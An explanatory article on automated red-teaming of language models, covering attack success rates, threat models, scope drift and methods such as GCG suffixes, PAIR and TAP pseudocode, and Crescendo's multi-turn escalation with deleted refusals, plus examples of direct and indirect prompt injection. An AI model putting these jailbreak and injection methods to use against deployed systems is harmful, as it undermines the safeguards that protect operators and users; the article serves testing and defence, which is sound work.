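# Automated red-teaming of large language models: how attack generation scales and where it loses domain relevance

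## What an automated red-team test consists of

Automated red-teaming is the use of software, usually a language model, to write and run adversarial tests against another language model or an application built on one, such as a chatbot, coding assistant or customer-service agent. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue or answer the text it receives. Developers use adversarial tests to make the system fail, for example by insulting a user, revealing private data or taking an action that its operator forbids, so that they can find these failures before users or attackers do. Software can produce hundreds of thousands of tests where a team of people would produce thousands. However, even a large number of successful attacks may reveal little about the system that people actually use.

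### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) reports that the US military formally used the term "red team" as early as the 1960s, for the side that modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour. In one long-lived example, a US Navy programme begun in the early 1970s looked for ways the Soviet Union might put American missile submarines at risk. The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003) praised that programme but judged the Pentagon's overall record with red teams "mixed at best". One cause of failure it listed was that a red team mirrors its own side's thinking instead of capturing the adversary's.

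Computer security adopted red teaming in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency began using red teams on classified systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines a red team as a group authorised to emulate a potential adversary's attack, so that defenders learn what a successful attack would do and which defences work.

The meaning of red-teaming widened again with generative AI. Red teams still probe a model's security, but Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues note in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024) that these teams increasingly also provoke hateful, biased or incorrect responses. This complicates the test, because someone has to decide whether a chatbot's answer was harmful, which is less clear-cut than whether an intruder reached a protected file.

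### Why hand-written tests became a bottleneck

At first, people wrote most of these tests by hand. In one of the largest such efforts, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), 324 US crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with Anthropic's chatbots and tried to "make the AI behave badly". Most conversations lasted one to four turns, after which the worker rated the attempt from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). The workers produced 38,961 attacks. Most earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations, or under two dollars an attack and perhaps $60,000 to $75,000 in total wages.

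A large laboratory can afford that sum, but it pays for only one round of testing by people whose expertise the researchers did not know. Specialists cost more, and each new version of a model needs testing again. Hiring many workers also did not guarantee variety, since about 50 of them produced roughly 80% of the attacks.

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had made the case for automation earlier the same year in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. Their example was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users provoked into sending racist and sexual tweets to more than 50,000 followers. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked this one. They argued that tests that depend on human effort and imagination will keep leaving such gaps.

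### One cycle of a test

Suppose that an online shop runs a chat assistant which may grant discounts of up to 10% and must refer anything larger to staff. A tester wants to know whether a customer could talk it into more. One cycle runs as follows:

1. The tester sets an attack goal, meaning the specific violation that the attack tries to cause. Here it is a discount above 10% without staff approval.
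2. The attacker, which is the program or language model that generates the adversarial inputs, writes a message. It might pose as a regular customer to whom an employee promised a larger reduction last week.
3. The target, which is the model or application under test, answers. Suppose that it declines, but mentions that the shop makes exceptions for damaged goods.
4. The judge decides whether the attack succeeded. A judge can be a person, a program or another language model. In this case it records a failure.
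5. The attacker receives the reply and the verdict and revises its approach, perhaps by asking about a scratched item.

The cycle repeats until the judge records a success or the attacker runs out of tries. NIST (2025) describes the same arrangement of attacker model, target model and judge in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, and notes that an attack can be refined without human intervention. Simpler set-ups skip the revision and send a large batch of inputs that the attacker wrote in advance.

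The tester has to decide what counts as a successful attack before the run, because judges that check different evidence can reach different verdicts. For example, the shop's assistant might say it has applied a 40% discount while the order system still charges the full price. A judge that reads only the reply would record a success, while an oracle, which is a judge that checks execution records or the state of the application, would record a failure. The right verdict depends on what the shop stands to lose. A promise alone can have legal consequences. Gillespie and colleagues cite the case of Air Canada, which was held legally responsible in 2024 for an incorrect claim by its customer-support chatbot.

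### Types of attack and access

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help that its rules forbid. A prompt injection is an input that makes a model follow instructions from a source with no authority to give them. Injection is possible because a language model receives its operator's instructions and everyone else's text through the same channel, with no reliable marker of which is which.

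Prompt injection is direct if the user types the input, as when a customer persuades the shop's assistant to disregard its discount limit. It is indirect if the attacker places the instructions in content that the model reads, such as a product review, an email or a web page. For example, a dishonest supplier could hide a line in a product description telling the assistant to recommend that product above all others. Indirect injection often harms an ordinary user of the assistant. The categories overlap in practice, and NIST notes that an injected jailbreak can override the operator's instructions.

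Attackers also differ in what they can see and change. With black-box access, an attacker can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the model's internal workings. With white-box access, the attacker also has the model's parameters. The attacker-target-judge cycle needs only black-box access, which is all that most outsiders have to a commercial system. For an indirect injection, the attacker must control something the model will read. Testers set out these assumptions in a threat model, which describes who the attacker is, what they can access, what they want and what counts as success.

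### Attack success rate

The usual summary of a test is the attack success rate. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found it in 66 of them. In its basic form:

attack success rate = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

Some researchers calculate the success rate over attack goals instead of attempts, and the two rates can differ widely. Suppose the shop's tester sets five goals and allows 20 attempts at each. If eight of the 100 attempts succeed, all on the same two goals, the success rate is 8% of attempts but 40% of goals within 20 attempts. Readers can't interpret either rate well unless the tester states the unit and the number of attempts allowed.

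The rate also varies between runs, because language models usually generate text partly at random. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) therefore suggests repeating a test several times before treating its result as a benchmark. The rate also depends on the judge, because judges differ in what they count as harmful.

### The first large demonstration

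The study by Perez and colleagues is the usual starting point for red-teaming one language model with another. Their target was a chatbot based on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. The attacker was Gopher as well, with a different prompt. The judge was a smaller version of Gopher, which the researchers had trained to estimate the probability that a reply was offensive. They compared four ways of generating questions:

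- Zero-shot generation: the attacker simply continued a list of questions to ask someone. It produced half a million distinct questions, of which 3.7% drew an offensive reply, giving 18,444 failures.
- Few-shot generation: the researchers put earlier questions into the attacker's prompt as examples, strongly favouring those that had drawn offensive replies. This raised the success rate while keeping similar variety.
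- Supervised learning: they trained the attacker on the questions that had worked. The success rate was similar to that of few-shot generation, but the questions were less varied.
- Reinforcement learning: they rewarded the attacker when the judge scored a reply as offensive, and penalised it for drifting too far from its starting behaviour.

With a weak drift penalty, reinforcement learning drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, over ten times the zero-shot rate. But 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". Asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible tended to work, so the attacker repeated that question. This is an early case of mode collapse, the tendency of a trained attacker to repeat one narrow kind of attack. A somewhat stronger penalty produced questions about as difficult and varied as a set written by paid human adversaries for an earlier project.

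The generated questions also exposed failures that the human-written set had missed. Of the 100 noun phrases most strongly linked to offensive replies, 37 did not appear in the human data. The human adversaries also relied more on rudeness, with 36% of their questions being offensive themselves, compared with 2.3% of the zero-shot questions. This is reasonable evidence that the two approaches complement each other, although it covers only one chatbot and one type of harm.

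For other harms, Perez and colleagues changed the attacker's prompt, the judge or both. A program that searched replies for 13 consecutive words from the training data found them in 1,709 replies. Another 100,000 questions asking for phone numbers drew 3,206 replies containing one, and some of the numbers belonged to real people. The judge could flag harmless replies and miss harmful ones. They presented the method as a complement to manual testing and said it would not find every failure.

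### Automated and autonomous tests

In an automated test, people choose the goals and methods, and software carries them out. The test is autonomous if the system also chooses some of the goals, methods or next steps. Most real systems are somewhere between the two.

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes one common mix of human and automated work, in which people write a first set of prompts and software expands it. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes a more automated method. People name a broad category, such as illicit advice, a language model proposes specific goals within it, and a second model learns to achieve them. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) is closer to fully autonomous, since it generates its own test prompts and records how well each attack strategy has worked.

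Network security researchers distinguish finer degrees of autonomy. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) defines three modes for an attacking agent: it follows an expert's list of tasks, breaks the objective into tasks itself, or is given only the objective and works out everything else. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) sorts security tools into six levels, from no tools to full autonomy, and places most systems of mid-2025 in the middle. One example is XBOW, a penetration-testing system that its makers advertised as needing no human input, although their own security team reviewed its findings before submitting them. AI agents have become much more capable since then, but it still matters which decisions people made in any test described as autonomous.

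The people running an automated test usually make at least one important decision: how to word the instructions. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 190 of them automated. They then ran 22,500 attacks against five models, using 45 versions of the instructions and keeping the attacker model and attack method fixed. Instructions with examples of harm, for instance, were associated with higher attack success rates, and those with explicit definitions of harm with lower ones. Feffer, Qian and colleagues conclude that "Risk coverage is a design decision rather than a discovery", meaning that the instructions limit which harms a test can find, however many attacks the software runs.

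### Why volume does not guarantee relevance

Domain relevance is the degree to which attack goals, inputs and success criteria match what could go wrong in a particular deployment. For the shop, an unauthorised discount is a relevant goal. Relevant inputs include a message a customer could type or a product description a supplier could edit. A relevant success criterion might be a changed price in the order system or a promise the shop would have to honour.

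A test can fall short on any of these and still produce thousands of successes. An attacker might get the shop's assistant to write offensive jokes in half of all attempts. The shop should fix that, but it would have learned nothing about its discounts. Srivastava and colleagues similarly argue that the attack success rate for a banking chatbot, and any comparison with another application's rate, can mislead unless the test inputs fall within banking and finance.

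Researchers often test the model alone, but many failures arise in the application around it. Majumdar and colleagues criticise AI red-teaming in general on these grounds. An application adds customer records, payment tools and business rules, which create new ways to fail. A general-purpose attacker that has no information about these additions has the same weakness as a military red team that behaves like its own side instead of the enemy.

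Optimisation can make matters worse, because an attacker that learns from its judge will produce more of whatever the judge rewards. The "invisible" questions had a high success rate but mostly repeated one discovery. Perez and colleagues treat a search that finds nothing as evidence of low risk only for the kinds of input tested. Polite answers to half a million conversation-opening questions would give the shop no evidence about its discount rule.

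## Defining what to test and rejecting attacks that leave the scope

A tester has to decide which failures matter, and who could cause them, before the attack starts. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, lists planning, reconnaissance and attack surface mapping before exploitation in its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026). Automated attackers often drift from their goal as they rewrite their prompts, so the tester also needs a way to notice when this happens.

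### A threat model in three parts

In a clinical trial, the survival rate among the participants is an estimate of how a wider group of patients would fare. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat attack success rates in the same way. A rate from a test is an estimate of something, and the tester should be able to state what. For this purpose they define a probabilistic threat model with three parts, (s, D, C):

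- s is the success criterion. It takes a goal and the target's response, and gives 1 if the response is an undesirable behaviour and 0 if not.
- D is a distribution over attack goals. It sets which goals count and how much weight each one has.
- C is the set of conditions, such as what the attacker knows, what resources they have and whether they can practise on the target itself.

With one attempt per goal, the quantity that the test should estimate is

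α = Pr[ s(L(τ(P)); P) = 1 ], with P drawn from D

Here P is the goal, τ(P) is the input the attacker builds from it, and L(τ(P)) is the target's response. The criterion s compares the response with P rather than τ(P), so an attack should not count if τ(P) is a request for something else.

Testers rarely have s or D, so they use a judge in place of s and a finite list of prompts in place of D. Either substitute can make the test unrepresentative of the deployment. A success criterion can also be exact but useless. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of counting any response that contains the word "hibiscus" as a success.

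The choice of D can change the measured success rate severalfold. Suppose the shop's assistant also handles refunds, and three kinds of refund fraud succeed in 2%, 10% and 40% of single attempts. If the tester weights them equally, the success rate is about 17%. If the tester instead uses the shop's records, which show that 70% of real attempts are of the first kind, 25% of the second and 5% of the third, the rate is about 6%. Only the second figure estimates how often the shop's actual fraudsters would succeed, and only if they are about as skilled as the test attacker.

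The test conditions matter just as much. If the test lets the attacker edit the assistant's standing instructions, which no customer can do, the resulting attack success rate does not apply to the system the shop runs.

Chouldechova and colleagues accept that red-teaming often serves as an existence proof, where one good example is enough to show a weakness, so some tests do not need D. But even a single example needs a defensible success criterion and realistic conditions, or it may show a weakness that nobody could exploit.

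### General lists of harms

The easiest source of goals is a general taxonomy of harms. *AutoRedTeamer* can start from just the names of 314 risk categories in a published taxonomy. Such a list takes the tester almost no effort and covers harms the operator may not have considered, but it will not contain the shop's refund rule.

General lists can also lag behind what models are now used for. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) points out that most content-safety datasets have few or no examples of malware generation, data theft or the exploitation of known coding flaws. It adds that an attacker trained against a typical content-safety classifier might learn only to elicit profanity, even if the classifier can detect much else.

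The wording of the prompts is another weakness. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found that AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used sets of harmful requests, contain many phrases that make bad intent obvious, such as "without getting caught". They argue that real attackers rarely use such phrases. The requests also repeat one another. At a strict similarity threshold of 0.95, over 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests were near-identical to at least one other. Golchin and Wetter work for Labelbox, a company that sells training data, and they judged duplication against a set of school maths problems, not a sample of real attacks. Even so, near-identical requests make a benchmark look more thorough than it is, because refusing 20 versions of one blunt request is roughly the same as passing one test.

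Some goals on these lists are not violations at all. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 "harmful" prompts for a large comparison of jailbreaks, ten for each of 16 categories based on the usage policies of Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. Even with no jailbreak, the judge marked between 31% and 52% of them as successful, depending on the model, and 80% to 94% in categories such as adult content. Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and found that answering many of them would not violate any reasonable reading of the policies, which explains the high rates more simply than very unsafe models would. Examples include a request for tips on using adult dating apps and a question about how adult content creators manage their online presence.

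They then checked the ten prompts on political activities one by one, against the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force at the time:

| Would complying break the policy? | Prompts |
|---|---|
| Clearly yes | 1 |
| Borderline | 7 |
| Clearly no | 2 |

Many of the prompts asked whether the model could do something forbidden, without asking it to do so. Another prompt requested campaign materials for various demographic groups but left out the word "political", and Meta's Llama 3 treated it as a marketing question. Llama 3 refused the one prompt that was a clear violation.

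Chu and colleagues reported that jailbreaks in this category succeeded over 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's explicit ban. Chouldechova and colleagues call that conclusion misleading, and they seem right. Other readers might classify some borderline prompts differently, but a list in which only one prompt in ten is a clear violation cannot be used to measure how often a model breaks the rule.

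### The operator's own rules

An operator's policies are a better starting point for a particular deployment, because they name actions that the system must not take. Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, started from the booking and cancellation rules of a simulated airline. An existing benchmark supplied 50 customer requests, together with the correct actions for each. The researchers turned them into attack goals in three steps:

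1. They ran an agent that ignored the airline's policy on every request.
2. They listed the actions this agent took that were missing from the correct list.
3. They checked by hand which of those actions broke a rule, such as cancelling a non-refundable ticket.

Only 20 of the 50 requests led to a breach. The other 30 would have made a red-team test larger without testing the policy. For a simulated shop, the researchers added a rule that the agent must authenticate customers before sensitive actions, which gave them 30 more cases.

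Knowing the policy also helped the attacker. In the airline tests, with four runs of each case, an attacker that had read the rules succeeded in 70.0% of attempts. A well-known general-purpose jailbreak succeeded in 35.0%, less than the 42.5% for a simulated customer who asked for the forbidden action without any strategy. An airline that tested only with the general jailbreak would have badly underestimated its risk.

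Testers can also use written rules to choose precise test cases. *Context2Agent Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can learn a company's rules, includes pairs of cases on either side of a threshold, such as flight delays of 179 and 180 minutes. Its designers also check that every graded point traces back to a stated rule, which would have caught many of the 160 prompts.

However, a policy covers only what its writers thought of, as Microsoft's experience with Tay showed. Policies also tend to protect the operator and may barely address harm to customers or bystanders. One remedy is to add rules from outside the company. For a telecoms agent, *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) combines T-Mobile's privacy notice and service terms with industry security standards and US telecoms regulations. Asking users what they worry about would also help, but *Organization Matters* (2025),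 an interview study of red-teaming practitioners, reports that red teams often overlook user research or give it low priority.

### Logs and incidents

Records of real use can show which goals people pursue, and how often. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that this matters most when a tester compares risks. If a model fails more often on adult content than on crime, the two lists of prompts may differ in difficulty. They liken this to giving a novice test in one subject and a graduate test in another. If both sets of goals reflect the harmful requests that real users send, the comparison shows which risk the model fails on more often in ordinary use.

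A new product has no logs, though, and existing logs contain only what people have already tried. They also probably undercount the most successful attacks, since a successful refund fraud may look like an ordinary refund. Rare but very damaging failures will hardly appear. It therefore makes sense to take most goals from the operator's policies, use logs to weight them, and use a general taxonomy to look for gaps.

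### Turning a refund rule into a test

Suppose the shop lets the assistant refund an order up to 30 days after delivery but requires staff approval for any later refund. To test this rule, it helps to separate three things, as *GreyZone* (2026) does: the violation to cause, the interfaces and content the attacker can reach, and the input sent through them. The tester has to define the first two before the attacker writes the input.

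| Part of the test | Choice for the refund rule |
|---|---|
| Attack goal | A refund on an order delivered 45 days ago, without staff approval |
| What the attacker can touch | Chat messages, uploaded photos, the reason box on the returns form, the customer's own profile |
| What the attacker cannot touch | The assistant's instructions, delivery dates, staff notes, payment records |
| Other conditions | One ordinary customer account, 20 messages per conversation, five conversations |
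| Success check | The payment records show a refund for that order, and the approval log has no matching entry |

A program can run the success check without interpreting the conversation. Before the test, the tester can enter one approved refund and one unapproved refund by hand to confirm that the check distinguishes between them.

The check would miss a written promise of a refund, which needs its own goal and a judge that reads the replies. Some failures also fall outside the goal, such as the assistant crashing or refunding a different customer's order by mistake. Nakash and colleagues stress that an agent can fail without the attacker succeeding, and they count only the specific unauthorised action that the attacker wanted. *ASPIRE* (2026), a red-teaming system for agents, gives its judge the intended harm as a fixed reference and tells it to distinguish that harm from any other. The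 shop would want to know about a refund to the wrong customer, but it should not count that refund in the success rate for late refunds.

The tester should also include some legitimate requests, such as a refund on day 30, because an assistant that refuses every request would withstand every attack on the rule but be useless to the shop.

### How attacks drift

Even with these measures, the attacks may stop testing the refund rule, because each rewrite can remove part of the goal.

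An attack can end up asking for something other than what it was meant to test. After many refusals, the attacker might ask the assistant to explain how late refunds work, get a helpful answer and record a success. *JailbreakSkill* (2026) calls this "semantic drift" and identifies it by a harmless or unrelated answer. The target model can also stray from the request. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that translate a request into a less common language. In 31 of the 50 final responses they read from one model, the model had only translated the request back into English. A judge that looks only for refusal phrases would count these as successes.

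The goal can also change before the attacker writes anything. Padmakumar and colleagues trained an attacker to pursue goals described in plain language, including goals it had not seen in training. For each goal, a larger language model first produced specific examples and ways to disguise the request, and a template turned these into instructions for the attacker. The researchers scored the unseen goals with the detectors in garak, an open-source tool that scans language models for weaknesses.

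The attacker that did best in validation succeeded in 29.35% of attempts on unseen goals, up from 20.87% before training. But both versions scored zero on some of these goals, because the preparation step had altered them so much that the attacker's aim no longer matched what the detector checked for. One goal was to make the target produce an image link with private data hidden in its web address. The detector searched for an image, but the instructions did not fully specify that the output had to contain one, so the attacks were related to the goal but could not score.

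The test had hardly touched the goals in question, so those zeros are little evidence that the targets were robust. More attacks from the same instructions would have made the false reassurance more convincing. Padmakumar and colleagues conclude that testers need to vet goal descriptions carefully. A simple precaution is to write one response by hand that clearly meets the goal, confirm that the detector accepts it, and then read a few of the attacker's instructions to see whether they ask for that response.

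Drift can also inflate a success rate. In an earlier experiment by the same team, the goal was to elicit malware, but the detector checked only whether the response contained code. The attacker learned to make a vague request for a security script, which usually produced some code and so counted as a success.

The supposed user also becomes implausible. By the twentieth revision, the shop's "customer" might claim to be its founder, a bank inspector and a character in a novel. Real fraudsters lie, so a false claim is not enough to disqualify an attack. A better test is whether somebody who wanted a refund might try it. Fixing the facts of the case and varying only the customer's behaviour also helps. *Context2Agent Bench* does this with 14 customer behaviours, which change how and when a customer reveals information but never the underlying details or the correct outcome.

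Finally, the attack may depend on an input that could never reach the system. *GPT-Red* (2026), which describes an automated attacker built at OpenAI, notes that real attackers cannot control everything in the target's run. For the shop, an attack that writes instructions into the delivery record is invalid if only the courier's software can edit that record. This is the easiest kind of drift to prevent, because the test software can block the attacker from writing outside the permitted fields. If the shop worries that someone might break into the courier's system, it should test that separately under a different threat model.

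### Relevance checks

Software can enforce a list of permitted fields, but deciding whether an attack still has the same purpose takes judgement. *AutoRedTeamer* uses a language model for this. Its relevance checker receives the tester's original input, the scope that another model derived from it, and the current test cases with the target's responses. It marks each case as acceptable, in need of refinement, or irrelevant. For instance, a prompt that attacks the placeholder "[specific race]" instead of a named race needs refinement. When a case has moved too far from the scope, the system generates a replacement.

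This keeps later rounds closer to the subject, but it does not fully protect the results. In the published pseudocode, the system adds a successful attack to its list before checking its relevance, and does not remove it if the check fails. The judge sees the scope, which offers some protection, but the scope comes from a general risk category, so an attack can be relevant to "fraud" and have no bearing on the shop. *AutoRedTeamer* states that the system may find narrow weaknesses that do not carry over to real-world scenarios.

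A stricter approach is to make relevance part of the definition of success. In Qi, Wu and colleagues' *DARWIN* (2026), an attack on a language model counts only if two yes-or-no tests both come out as 1:

success = (the rewritten prompt keeps the original intent) × (the response fulfils the original intent)

*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) instead uses a graded score from 0 to 100 for how well a changed instruction keeps its original goal. A score of 75 means that only a minor constraint or sub-task has changed. When the goal comes from a rule, even a minor change can determine whether the request breaks that rule. For example, moving the delivery date from 45 days ago to 25 would leave almost all of the refund request intact but turn the violation into a permitted refund.

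Another approach ignores the wording of the attack and judges only the response. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) does this because rewriting might turn a malicious prompt into a harmless one. An automated judge compares the response with the original request, and an attack counts only if the response is at least as harmful as a baseline response. *SEMA* (2026) uses a similar comparison in training, rewarding the attacker partly for how well the target's final answer matches the original intent. Judging the response this way is closer to Chouldechova and colleagues' definition, in which s takes the response and the original goal.

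### What the filters throw away

Every filter makes mistakes, and they can be hard to see in the final success rate. Suppose a judge marks 400 attacks as successful, of which 100 are genuine successes and 300 drifted from the goal. A filter that catches 90% of the drifted attacks and wrongly rejects 10% of the genuine successes leaves 120 attacks. A quarter of these drifted, and the filter has also discarded ten genuine successes.

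A filter's accuracy is also difficult to measure. *Beyond Fixed and Dynamic Prompts* (2025) tests templates that scatter a harmful request through a longer text. GPT-4o had to pick the original request from a list of 22, and was right 86.59% of the time. The other 13% or so of prompts may have lost the original intent, or GPT-4o may have failed to recognise it. The test is also fairly lenient, since a prompt that no longer contains a harmful request can still be closest to the right item on the list.

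The real attacks that a filter rejects are unlikely to be a random sample. *Jailbreak-R1* (2025) uses a consistency check that requires the main nouns and actions of the original goal, or close synonyms, to appear explicitly in what the attack asks for. This rule is easy to apply, but it favours attacks that state their purpose, which capable attackers often avoid doing. The policy-aware attacker that Nakash and colleagues built has a component dedicated to withholding true facts that would lead the agent to refuse.

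In the shop, a customer might never mention a late refund, but instead ask the assistant to correct a "wrong" delivery date and then make what now looks like an ordinary refund request. A filter that searches for words from the attack's goal could reject this attack, even though it would expose a serious flaw, that the assistant can change the record the refund rule depends on. A filter that keeps only messages a customer might plausibly send could also reject a strange message that a determined fraudster would copy from a web forum.

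Training the attacker against the filter is also risky, because the attacker will learn to produce attacks that the filter accepts, and unusual ones may disappear from the test before anyone has seen them. Filtering after the run is safer in this respect, but it uses more attempts on irrelevant attacks.

A tester should keep a separate list of successful attacks that the scope filter rejected, exclude them from the success rate, and have someone read at least a sample. Where an oracle is available, its result should usually override a filter that checks only the prompt. If the shop's payment records show an unapproved late refund, and the attacker used only channels open to a customer, the attack achieved its goal even if the conversation looks odd.

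## Attackers that write and revise prompts

The main methods of writing attacks differ in what information they use from the target. A fixed template uses none, token optimisation uses the target's parameters, and most other methods use the target's replies to write new prompts. Researchers usually count the queries (prompts sent to the target) that an attack needs, although the attacker and the judge also take computing time.

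### Fixed templates

A template is a ready-made text with a gap for the forbidden request. It might wrap the request in a role-play or encode it so that it no longer looks like ordinary English. The tester inserts each request and sends the result, which requires black-box access and one query per attempt. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), a study of how much computation attacks use, includes an attack that picks at random from eight such templates.

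Templates work mainly against weakly protected models. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) tested ten of the most popular templates from a public website on 100 harmful requests. The average template succeeded on 56% of the requests with Vicuna, an open model with little safety training, but on 20% with GPT-3.5, 3% with GPT-4 and none with Llama-2 or two Claude models. The researchers had picked the ten most successful templates, so a typical one would do worse. They also note that a filter could catch the templates' distinctive wording.

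A developer can still use templates to quickly check whether a new version of a model has an old weakness that had been fixed. But templates are a poor test of the shop's refund rule, because only the inserted goal relates to refunds.

### Optimising strings of tokens

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which adds a string of tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) to the end of a request and searches for a string that makes the model comply. In each round, GCG uses the model's parameters to estimate which token replacements would make a compliant reply more likely, tests a batch of them and keeps the best. The resulting suffix usually looks like gibberish.

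Chao and colleagues ran GCG for 500 rounds of 512 candidates, or about 256,000 queries per request. This took 1.8 hours on a high-end graphics processor and succeeded on 56% of requests with Vicuna and 2% with Llama-2. GCG also optimises only a proxy for success. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out that the suffix with the best optimisation score may still fail to produce a jailbreak.

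Outsiders cannot run this search on a commercial model, but they can find a suffix on an open model and try it on the commercial one. Suffixes that Chao and colleagues found on Vicuna succeeded 57% of the time on GPT-3.5, but only 4% on GPT-4 and Gemini and never on Claude. The suffixes are also gibberish, which is easy to detect. A filter that blocks improbable text cut GCG's success on Vicuna from 56% to 3%. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) found that an attack that rewrote the whole prompt succeeded against GPT-4.1 in fewer iterations than one that changed only a suffix.

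Token optimisation therefore suits a developer who has the model's parameters and wants to know its worst-case behaviour. It is much less useful to a business that rents a model and is concerned about how it behaves with customers.

### PAIR: revising a prompt after each reply

Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), which Chao and colleagues introduced, replaces the token search with a language model that rewrites the whole prompt. The attacker's instructions contain the goal and some examples of possible approaches. In outline:

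```
history = empty
repeat up to K times:
    prompt  = attacker(goal, history)
    reply   = target(prompt)
    verdict = judge(goal, prompt, reply)
    if verdict is success: return prompt
    add prompt, reply and verdict to history
```

Each prompt starts a new conversation with the target, but the attacker's context includes all its earlier attempts. With each prompt, the attacker also writes a short assessment of what it has improved.

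A tester can use this loop to revise one idea many times or to start many separate attempts. Chao and colleagues found that successes were most likely at the first or second query. With more than 50 revisions, the success rate fell because the attacker kept repeating itself. They settled on 30 separate streams of at most three prompts each, or up to 90 queries per goal. Fresh starts seem to have contributed more than long revision.

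With these settings, PAIR succeeded on 88% of the 100 requests against Vicuna, using an average of ten queries per success. A typical run took 34 seconds and cost under three cents. PAIR succeeded on 73% of requests against Gemini-Pro, 48% against GPT-4, 4% against Llama-2, and 3% and 0% against the two Claude models.

In a separate comparison on Vicuna, removing the examples from the attacker's instructions lowered PAIR's success rate from 93% to 76%. This suggests that operators could easily adapt the method to a deployment by replacing the general examples with ones based on their own rules. GPT-3.5 did worse as an attacker than two smaller open models, and Chao and colleagues suspect that its safety training interfered.

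The judge also affects the result, because it determines when the loop stops. Chao and colleagues used Llama Guard, a classifier for harmful text. When checked against human labels, it wrongly flagged 7% of harmless responses and missed 47% of the jailbreaks. A judge that misses this many jailbreaks makes an attacker look weaker than it is and leads to further queries on goals the attacker has already achieved.

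### TAP: searching a tree and pruning it

Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, extended PAIR into a method they call Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). The attacker writes several variations of each promising prompt, and an evaluator model discards those that have drifted from the goal before they reach the target:

```
attempts = the goal, with an empty history
repeat up to d times:
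    candidates = b new prompts from the attacker for each attempt
    discard candidates that no longer ask for the goal
    for each remaining candidate:
        reply = target(candidate)
        score = judge(goal, reply)
        if score is the maximum: return candidate
        add candidate, reply and score to its history
    attempts = the w candidates with the highest scores
```

The TAP experiments used a branching factor of 4 and a maximum width and depth of 10, so a full round produced up to 40 new prompts. On 50 harmful requests, TAP succeeded on 90% against GPT-4 with an average of 28.8 queries, compared with 60% and 39.6 queries for PAIR. Both methods failed almost completely against Llama-2. Against Claude 3 Opus, TAP succeeded on 60% of requests and PAIR on 24%, but TAP needed about twice as many queries.

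Mehrotra and colleagues then removed one part of the method at a time, with GPT-4-Turbo as the target:

| Version | Requests that succeeded | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Full TAP | 84% | 22.5 |
| Without the off-topic check | 72% | 55.4 |
| Without branching | 48% | 33.1 |

*Tree of Attacks* compares its full method with a version without branching, run 40 times per request and counted as successful if any run succeeded. The full method still did better, so its advantage did not come only from extra tries. The paper explains that the off-topic check helps because irrelevant prompts can otherwise fill all ten places kept for the next round. Like other relevance filters, the check can reject good attacks, and because it removes prompts before they are sent to the target model, nobody learns whether they would have worked.

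### Attacks spread over a conversation

PAIR and TAP search for a single prompt that succeeds by itself. Crescendo, introduced in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024), starts with a harmless question related to the goal and moves toward the goal in small steps, with each message building on the target's last reply. If the target refuses, the attacker deletes the refused question from the target's history and rephrases it, up to ten times.

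To see why this works, the researchers studied a three-message conversation with Llama-2 70b that was meant to end in a paragraph containing a swear word. The estimated probability that the model would comply with the last message was 99.9% after both earlier messages, but 17.3% without the first. The probability fell below 1% if the last message mentioned the swear word instead of calling it "it". This is one example on one model, but it suggests that the target's own earlier text contributes heavily to its compliance. A filter that inspects each user message separately would find little to block.

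The automated version used GPT-4 as the attacker, with ten rounds per run and ten runs per goal. When GPT-4 was also the target, the attacker succeeded in 56.2% of runs and achieved 98% of the 50 goals at least once.

Deleting a refused message requires extra access. A program that calls a model directly can do it, but a customer in the shop's chat window probably can't and would have to start again. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025) adds that Crescendo works less well on a target that keeps little or no conversation history. The settings also vary between studies. *PsychoPass* (2026) ran Crescendo through PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source red-teaming toolkit, with eight turns and at most two deletions. Its recorded conversations leave out the deleted branches, so counting their turns would underestimate the number of queries.

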